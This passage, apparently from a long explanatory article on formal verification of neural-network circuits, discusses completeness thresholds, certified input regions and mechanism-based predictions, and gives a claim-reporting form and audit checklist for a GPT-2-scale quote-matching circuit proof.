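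They tested the method on 18 sets of strings, including balanced brackets. In one experiment, they started from a correct program and searched for a smaller equivalent one, using each counterexample from Kind2 to guide the search. The search succeeded for 15 of the 18 sets within the 300-second limit. For balanced brackets, it took 21 rounds, with about 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of verification. In another experiment, the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only strings allowed by a partial specification. The search succeeded for 11 of the 18 sets, but failed for balanced brackets.

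In the bracket task, a program learned from examples alone classified 99.5% of the test strings correctly. The verifier's equivalence check would reject that program because it is wrong on some strings.

These proofs concern programs, not trained weights. Jiang and colleagues find their programs by searching rather than by extracting them from a transformer. To apply such a proof to a circuit, a researcher would also have to prove that the circuit and the program agree at every length. The same kind of proof is missing when a surrogate is used on a domain too large to list.

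### When checking short inputs is enough

Bounded model checking examines every run of a system up to a chosen length. If there is no counterexample up to a length called the completeness threshold, there is none at any length. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues note in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that a threshold exists for every finite-state system and every property written in a standard logic for describing behaviour over time. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell explain in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking* that thresholds usually depend on features of the system such as its diameter, the largest number of steps in a shortest route between any two states.

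Finite automata give a simple example. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A result in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) implies that if two automata with at most n states agree on every string up to length 2n − 2, they agree on all strings.

The rule "accept if the first quote mark is double" needs three states: no quote yet, double first and single first. Suppose someone has proved that a circuit also behaves like an automaton with at most three states. The length threshold is then 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. The toy's alphabet of two quote marks and two letters gives 341 strings of length four or less, including the empty string. If the circuit follows the rule on all 341, it follows the rule on strings of every length.

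The limit on the number of states is essential because, without it, the circuit might follow the rule for the first 100 characters and then always answer "single", which no test on short strings would reveal. The toy circuit has no such limit, because the difference between its two counts can grow indefinitely.

The theoretical results for transformers are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues showed that an algorithm can calculate a threshold for a class of programs exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two of those programs are equivalent. One direction follows because, given a threshold, we could decide equivalence by testing every string up to that length.

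Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent, even if the programs have only two layers of counting. For any polynomial equation, they construct a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. The number of times each letter appears gives the value of a variable. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine which of these equations have solutions. The result also covers an idealized class of transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input gets longer.

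Real transformers run at a fixed precision, and Yang and colleagues found a threshold for a model of such transformers. The threshold grows exponentially with the size of the program, and they proved that some programs require strings that long. For a program of realistic size, nobody could run all the strings below the threshold. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a smaller, polynomial bound, but the bound applies to the length of strings in a compressed form, in which "a repeated 1,000 times" counts as short. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), it is still unknown whether practical bounds exist for some natural class between fixed-precision transformers and C-RASP.

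Thresholds can be very small when a program has a simple structure. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (Reinhard, 2024) studies them for programs that step through arrays. Suppose a loop should read every element of an array but always reads one place too far. Its last read falls outside any non-empty array, so checking an array with one element is enough to find the error. Checking an empty array would find nothing, because the loop would never run.

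A threshold for one quantity doesn't remove the limits on others. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) gives an example of a program that uses both an array and a list. A check with an array of size 2 covers arrays of every size, but the proof covers lists only up to the length checked, such as 15. A quote-circuit proof might similarly cover any number of letters but only a limited number of quote marks.

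Software engineers often rely on a looser idea, the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most bugs show up in small cases. *Larger scope to make sure?*, a discussion on a forum for users of the modelling language Alloy, credits it to Alloy's creator, Daniel Jackson. Alloy's analyser searches every case up to a chosen size, or scope. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* contrasts the hypothesis with a theorem that gives a threshold scope for certain formulas. If a search up to that threshold finds no counterexample, then none exists, whereas the hypothesis only makes a larger counterexample less likely.

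Experiments suggest the hypothesis is often useful. In *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021), a medium scope gave the best results on 23 of 31 benchmark programs. But one program, for noughts and crosses, had no valid inputs until arrays reached size 9, so a search limited to size 8 would have tested no valid inputs.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related shortcut, checking only a few positions in the output of programs that calculate with large arrays of numbers. Of 226 bugs, 218 showed up at the first position checked, but one of the others affected only about 0.1% of positions and took 1,289 tries to find. Shortcuts like these are good for finding bugs, but a single rare exception is enough to make a claim about every input false.

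### Regions around an input

Some proofs extend a result from one input to every input close enough to it. For example, the input guarantee of Hadad and colleagues requires a circuit's scores to stay close to the full model's throughout a region around an image. They compared circuits certified over the whole region with circuits found by testing on sampled images.

| Images | Sampling-based circuits that passed | Average time to find one | Certified circuits that passed | Average time to find one |
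|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger. On MNIST, for example, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampling-based circuits. A sampling-based circuit that failed the test could still choose the right class, because the test compares scores. The certified regions are small, and contain slightly altered versions of the original images, not new photographs of the same kind of object.

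Somani's proof of final-residual robustness also covers a region, but one inside the circuit. It contains vectors that the circuit might pass to its last step, and most of these vectors don't come from any prompt.

In the toy circuit, such a region contains no new combination of counts, even though the robustness proof is correct. The circuit's final residual is the pair of counts (c<sub>d</sub>, c<sub>s</sub>), which is (0, 1) for `a'b`, and the robustness radius around that point is 0.25. Since counts are whole numbers, (0, 1) is the only pair within that distance that a string can produce. The string `'"a`, on which the circuit breaks the first-quote rule, produces (1, 1), which is well outside the region.

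In a real circuit, a new prompt might produce a vector inside one of the certified regions, but the researcher would have to run the circuit to find out, and the run would also give the answer. The region becomes useful if the researcher can prove a limit on how far a whole class of changes moves the final residual. For example, if changing a variable name never moved any entry of the residual by more than 0.01, the answers to the 1,280 prompts would stay the same under any such change, because Somani's smallest certified radius is 0.01515.

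*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) builds regions from changes in wording. It studies interpretable replacement networks, which stand in for parts of a language model and have features that people can label. These include sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream, and transcoders, which imitate an MLP.

A sentence with ten words and four options for each word has 4<sup>10</sup> versions, just over a million. To avoid listing them, Ladner and Althoff take the embeddings of each word and its synonyms and form their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If a word and two synonyms had embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the hull would be the triangle with those corners, which also contains points such as (0.5, 0.5) that aren't the embedding of any of the three words. A proof over the combined hulls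 of all ten words covers every version of the sentence, but a failure might occur only at a point that no sentence can produce.

Ladner and Althoff bound how far the replacement network's output can be from that of the part of the model it replaces, for inputs within a region. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst error by finding a point where the error is large, and a verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, the errors grew in later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth isn't just a result of loose upper bounds.

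Retraining one sparse autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the region. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

These results aren't yet guaranteed to hold for every combination of synonyms. Current verifiers can't propagate the full set of sentences through all the layers of a language model. Ladner and Althoff instead run altered sentences through the model and form a hull from the activations at each layer. Because the layers are non-linear, a combination they didn't run could produce activations outside this hull.

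### Predicting behaviour from the mechanism

Understanding how a circuit works can also suggest what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the text instead of counting brackets, so they predicted that it would fail on long nested lists.

A simplified version shows how a proof over shorter inputs could miss this failure. Suppose each open bracket has a signal of 1, every other token has 0, and the circuit treats a list as nested if the average is above 0.05. After n tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 2/n, and a flat list with one has an average of 1/n. The circuit misclassifies nested lists of 40 tokens or more and flat lists of fewer than 20, so it makes no mistakes on inputs of 20 to 39 tokens. A proof over those lengths would be correct, but its result would not extend to nested lists of 40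 tokens or more.

Gao and colleagues' second prediction from the real mechanism was that adding an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list would raise the average and make the model close two brackets instead of one. Both predictions were right, and on long nested lists the unpruned model's errors followed the fall in the averaged signal. This is good evidence that the full model, and not only the pruned circuit, uses the averaging mechanism.

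The first prediction also shows the weakness of the small scope hypothesis for circuits like this one. The failure appears only on long lists, so a search restricted to short lists would miss it.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish how well an explanation fits the data used to create it from how well it predicts new data. They also distinguish general laws, such as "gases expand when heated at constant pressure", from statements that are true only by coincidence, such as "everyone on this school board is bald". A proof over a list of prompts can establish that a circuit follows a rule on all of them, but the circuit might still follow it there only by coincidence. Coincidence is less likely if the proposed mechanism also correctly predicts surprising failures.

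Successful predictions support a claim without proving it. Gao and colleagues tested two ways of misleading the model, and there may be others that their description gives no reason to try. But describing a mechanism helps a researcher decide where to look for counterexamples. For example, if a program head always reads from the most recent quote mark of either type, an apostrophe inside a double-quoted string should make the circuit answer "single".

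## Stating the result and auditing someone else's

A short description of a circuit proof nearly always omits some of the choices that limit the proof. A form with a separate slot for each choice makes the omissions easy to spot, and each empty slot marks a choice that readers will have to guess.

### A form for the claim

The right-hand column fills in the form for the quote circuit at GPT-2 scale.

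| Slot | What to write there | The GPT-2-scale quote circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Object checked | Whether the proof is about an original circuit, a surrogate or an altered model | An exported copy of a three-edge circuit in the calibrated artifact |
| Weights and hash | The file of weights and a fingerprint that identifies it | The checkpoint saved after calibration; its hash is in the public release |
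| Domain and size | The inputs, how many are different, and whether anyone used them to build the circuit | 1,280 different prompts, all used to build the circuit |
| Candidate tokens | The answers that the proof compares | The single and double closing quotes |
| Property | The exact statement, with any reference program, linked inputs or ε | Equivalence with "match the opening quote", invariance across the declared prompt pairs, edge necessity, and final-residual robustness at ε = 0.01 |
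| Deletion rule | What replaces deleted edges and everything outside the circuit | Zero |
| Arithmetic | Exact or rounded | Exact fractions |
| Solver answer | Clean, counterexample or unknown, for each property | No counterexample to equivalence, invariance or robustness; 640 witnesses for each edge |
| Measured but not proved | Relevant results from running the model | The full model answers all 1,280 prompts correctly, and 1,256 with both program heads deleted |

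People most often misidentify what a proof is about, because it usually concerns a translated copy of the thing they care about. The documentation for LeanDojo's *TorchLean*, a tool for verifying neural networks in the proof language Lean, states that the tool's checks concern the imported graph of the network and don't prove that this graph matches the Python program.

Anthropic is similarly careful about FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system consists of a paper, a protocol written in Lean and the code that runs, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check whether they do.

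FlashProve also helps with a weakness of the hash slot, which is that someone who sends prompts to a company's server has no file to hash. The provider commits to a set of weights once, then proves for each reply that those weights produced it. Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but in Anthropic's tests the overhead per GPU was about 72 times that of ordinary serving. Anyone applying a circuit proof to a hosted model would need this kind of evidence that the provider was running the weights that the circuit proof covers.

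A report also needs to identify the candidate tokens, because a token number is meaningless without the vocabulary it comes from. Somani therefore records the identities of the two quote tokens and a hash of the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Most readers will only ever see one sentence. An accurate one would be:

> A three-edge circuit in an altered GPT-2-sized model scores the right closing quote above the wrong one on all 1,280 prompts used to build the circuit. This result is for the circuit run on its own in exact arithmetic.

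This covers only equivalence, and a second sentence could add the other three properties. If there is room for just one more fact, it should be that the full model gets 1,256 of those prompts right without the installed programs, since most people would assume it couldn't.

### Four sentences that go too far

Each sentence in the left-hand column sounds like a reasonable summary of the same result, but needs a premise that nobody has proved.

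| Stronger sentence | Missing premise | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-2 closes quotes correctly" | OpenAI's GPT-2 ranks the right quote above every other token whenever a quote should close | The calibrated artifact ranked the right quote above the wrong one on all 1,280 prompts when run in PyTorch |
| "GPT-2 uses this circuit" | OpenAI's GPT-2 contains the same circuit, and its answers depend on what the circuit computes | The calibrated artifact needs its two installed programs, taken together, on 24 of the 1,280 prompts |
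| "The circuit is minimal" | No smaller circuit anywhere in the model gives the same answers | Deleting any one of the three edges changes the circuit's answer on 640 prompts |
| "The rule holds for longer prompts" | Nothing in a longer prompt can make the circuit choose the wrong quote | The circuit follows the rule on 1,280 listed prompts, whose range of lengths is on record |

The first two sentences even misidentify the model that the proof concerns. Somani trained the starting model on OpenWebText, a public replication of GPT-2's training data, with sparsemax and LeakyReLU already in place. Somani used OpenAI's released weights only for comparison, and the proof doesn't depend on them. "GPT-2 scale" describes the model's size and general design.

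The second sentence would still be too strong with "the calibrated artifact" in place of "GPT-2". People who hear that a model uses a circuit usually expect that disabling the circuit would disable the behaviour, and deleting the program heads mostly doesn't. The model does use the installed program in the weak sense that the program runs whenever the model does.

Calling the three-edge chain "minimal" is defensible if the word means only that no smaller part of the chain works. The writer should state that meaning, because most readers would take "minimal" to mean that the model contains no smaller circuit for the task.

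Splitting the calculation by opening token and position, as described earlier, might supply the missing premise about longer prompts, but only for the circuit and only up to the model's limit of 1,024 tokens. Somani doesn't attempt this.

### Verified, measured and not claimed

Somani divides the results at GPT-2 scale into what the paper verifies, what it measures and what it doesn't claim. The paper verifies the four properties of the circuit on the 1,280 prompts. Its measurements include the extra loss from removing normalization and the number of prompts the model still answers correctly with the program heads deleted.

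Somani doesn't claim to verify the unmodified model, or to show correct answers on other prompts or at arbitrary lengths, agreement over the full vocabulary, or global minimality. Somani also doesn't claim that the model lacks other routes to the answer, or that the proof covers PyTorch's rounded arithmetic bit for bit.

The guarantee that calibration can't create a new bypass follows from algebra, so it doesn't fit neatly under "verified" or "measured". It applies to this model only if training left the other parameters unchanged, and the evidence for that is a set of hashes.

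The abstract of the July revision mostly respects this division. It gives the number of prompts, specifies the arithmetic, and states that "the verified object is a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model". Its claims about the three-edge circuit do not go beyond the proof.

The paper's main fault is that its abstract reports 640 necessity witnesses for each edge without mentioning the causal audit, so a reader could easily conclude that the full model needs the circuit on half the prompts. A figure caption in the introduction encourages the same mistake with the statement that calibration is constrained so that the program "remains causally load-bearing". That is true of the circuit when it runs alone, but in the full model it is true on only 24 prompts. The introduction does warn that a route around the program may already have existed, but the abstract should have reported the 24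 prompts.

A sentence about fresh gates is also easy to misread. It contrasts a bracket circuit that needed all 144 heads with the three-edge quote circuit, and attributes the contrast to "untouched gates". But the three-edge circuit was never tested on a fresh gate. The quote circuit that was tested on one had 17 edges and got one prompt wrong. The sentence also describes bracket extraction as exact "only with all 144 heads". That was the result in three rounds with one extraction method, and it doesn't prove that no smaller exact circuit exists.

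The abstract is also selective about the small models. It reports that they passed all four checks, which is true of the original models, but omits the matched retraining that gave "unknown" on half the inputs. Every omission makes the work look somewhat stronger than it is, although the body of the paper discloses them all.

### An auditor's questions, cheapest first

According to Somani, version 1.0 of the public release contains the experimental protocols, an evidence manifest, compact versions of the artifacts and a verification record for each input, and the documentation gives the commands to run. The calibrated model, which an audit should include, is in a separate archive, and the manifest lists its SHA-256 hash. An outsider can answer the first three questions below from the release files but needs the model for the others.

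1. **How many of the inputs are different?** Count the distinct hashes, and count the pairs that the invariance claim links. Confidence should fall if there are far fewer distinct inputs than rows, as in the GPT-2 pilot. If there are no linked pairs of different inputs, the invariance result is empty.
2. **Did anyone use these inputs to build the circuit?** If so, as here, the proof still holds, but a perfect score is no evidence about other prompts.
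3. **Does every query have a definite answer?** The records should show a result for all 1,280 prompts and a witness for every edge. A missing row, or a timeout counted as a pass, means that the claim is unproved for that case.
4. **Is this the right model?** Compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the manifest. If they differ, any test of that file concerns some other model.
5. **Do the answers replay in ordinary code?** Run the circuit in PyTorch, both complete and with each edge deleted. A witness that doesn't change the answer points to an error in the translation, and so does a logit difference too large for rounding to explain.
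6. **Does the checker notice a planted error?** Change one of the reference program's answers and run the check again. If it still passes, its earlier passes are worthless.
7. **What does the full model do without the circuit?** Many correct answers should lower confidence that the model depends on the circuit. They have no bearing on whether the circuit follows the rule.
8. **Does the circuit work on new prompts?** One failure refutes any claim that covers the new prompt, and leaves the proof about the old ones intact.
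9. **Does the proof come out the same again?** A different result on even one prompt means that at least one of the two runs is wrong, and the claim should wait until someone finds out why.

Rerunning a proof comes last because it can take days when the circuit needs a real search. This proof took about a minute, so an auditor who has the model and a working copy of the software might as well rerun it early.

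The paper names the manifest that contains the released model's hash but doesn't print the hash, so anyone who cites the result should copy it into the claim. Otherwise, a later change to both the model and the manifest could go unnoticed. If the external archive disappeared, the hash could still identify a surviving copy but couldn't recreate the model.

An outsider can confirm that the frozen parameters in the calibrated model match their recorded hashes, but needs the model from before calibration to show that calibration left those parameters unchanged. Somani's description of the release mentions an archive only for the calibrated model. Without the earlier model, outsiders have to trust the record of its hashes. This affects the guarantee against new bypasses but not the proof of the four properties.

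Running the released verifier again would reveal a missing file or a result that the code doesn't produce. It would also repeat any bug in that code, so a separately written program is a better final test. FlashProve has two verifiers, one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean as a reference, and Help Net Security reports that they agreed on every test proof.

Lean takes the same precaution. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's proof checker has versions in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Mathematicians depend on that checker for proofs nobody could read, such as the roughly 17 million lines of code that prove the Riemann hypothesis. A second program for the quote circuit would be tiny by comparison.

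An auditor doesn't need to repeat the training, because the four properties depend only on the final weights. The proof would be just as valid if nobody knew how to reproduce those weights. Repeating the training would mean training the starting model and then removing its normalization, a step that alone used about 1.3 billion tokens of text.
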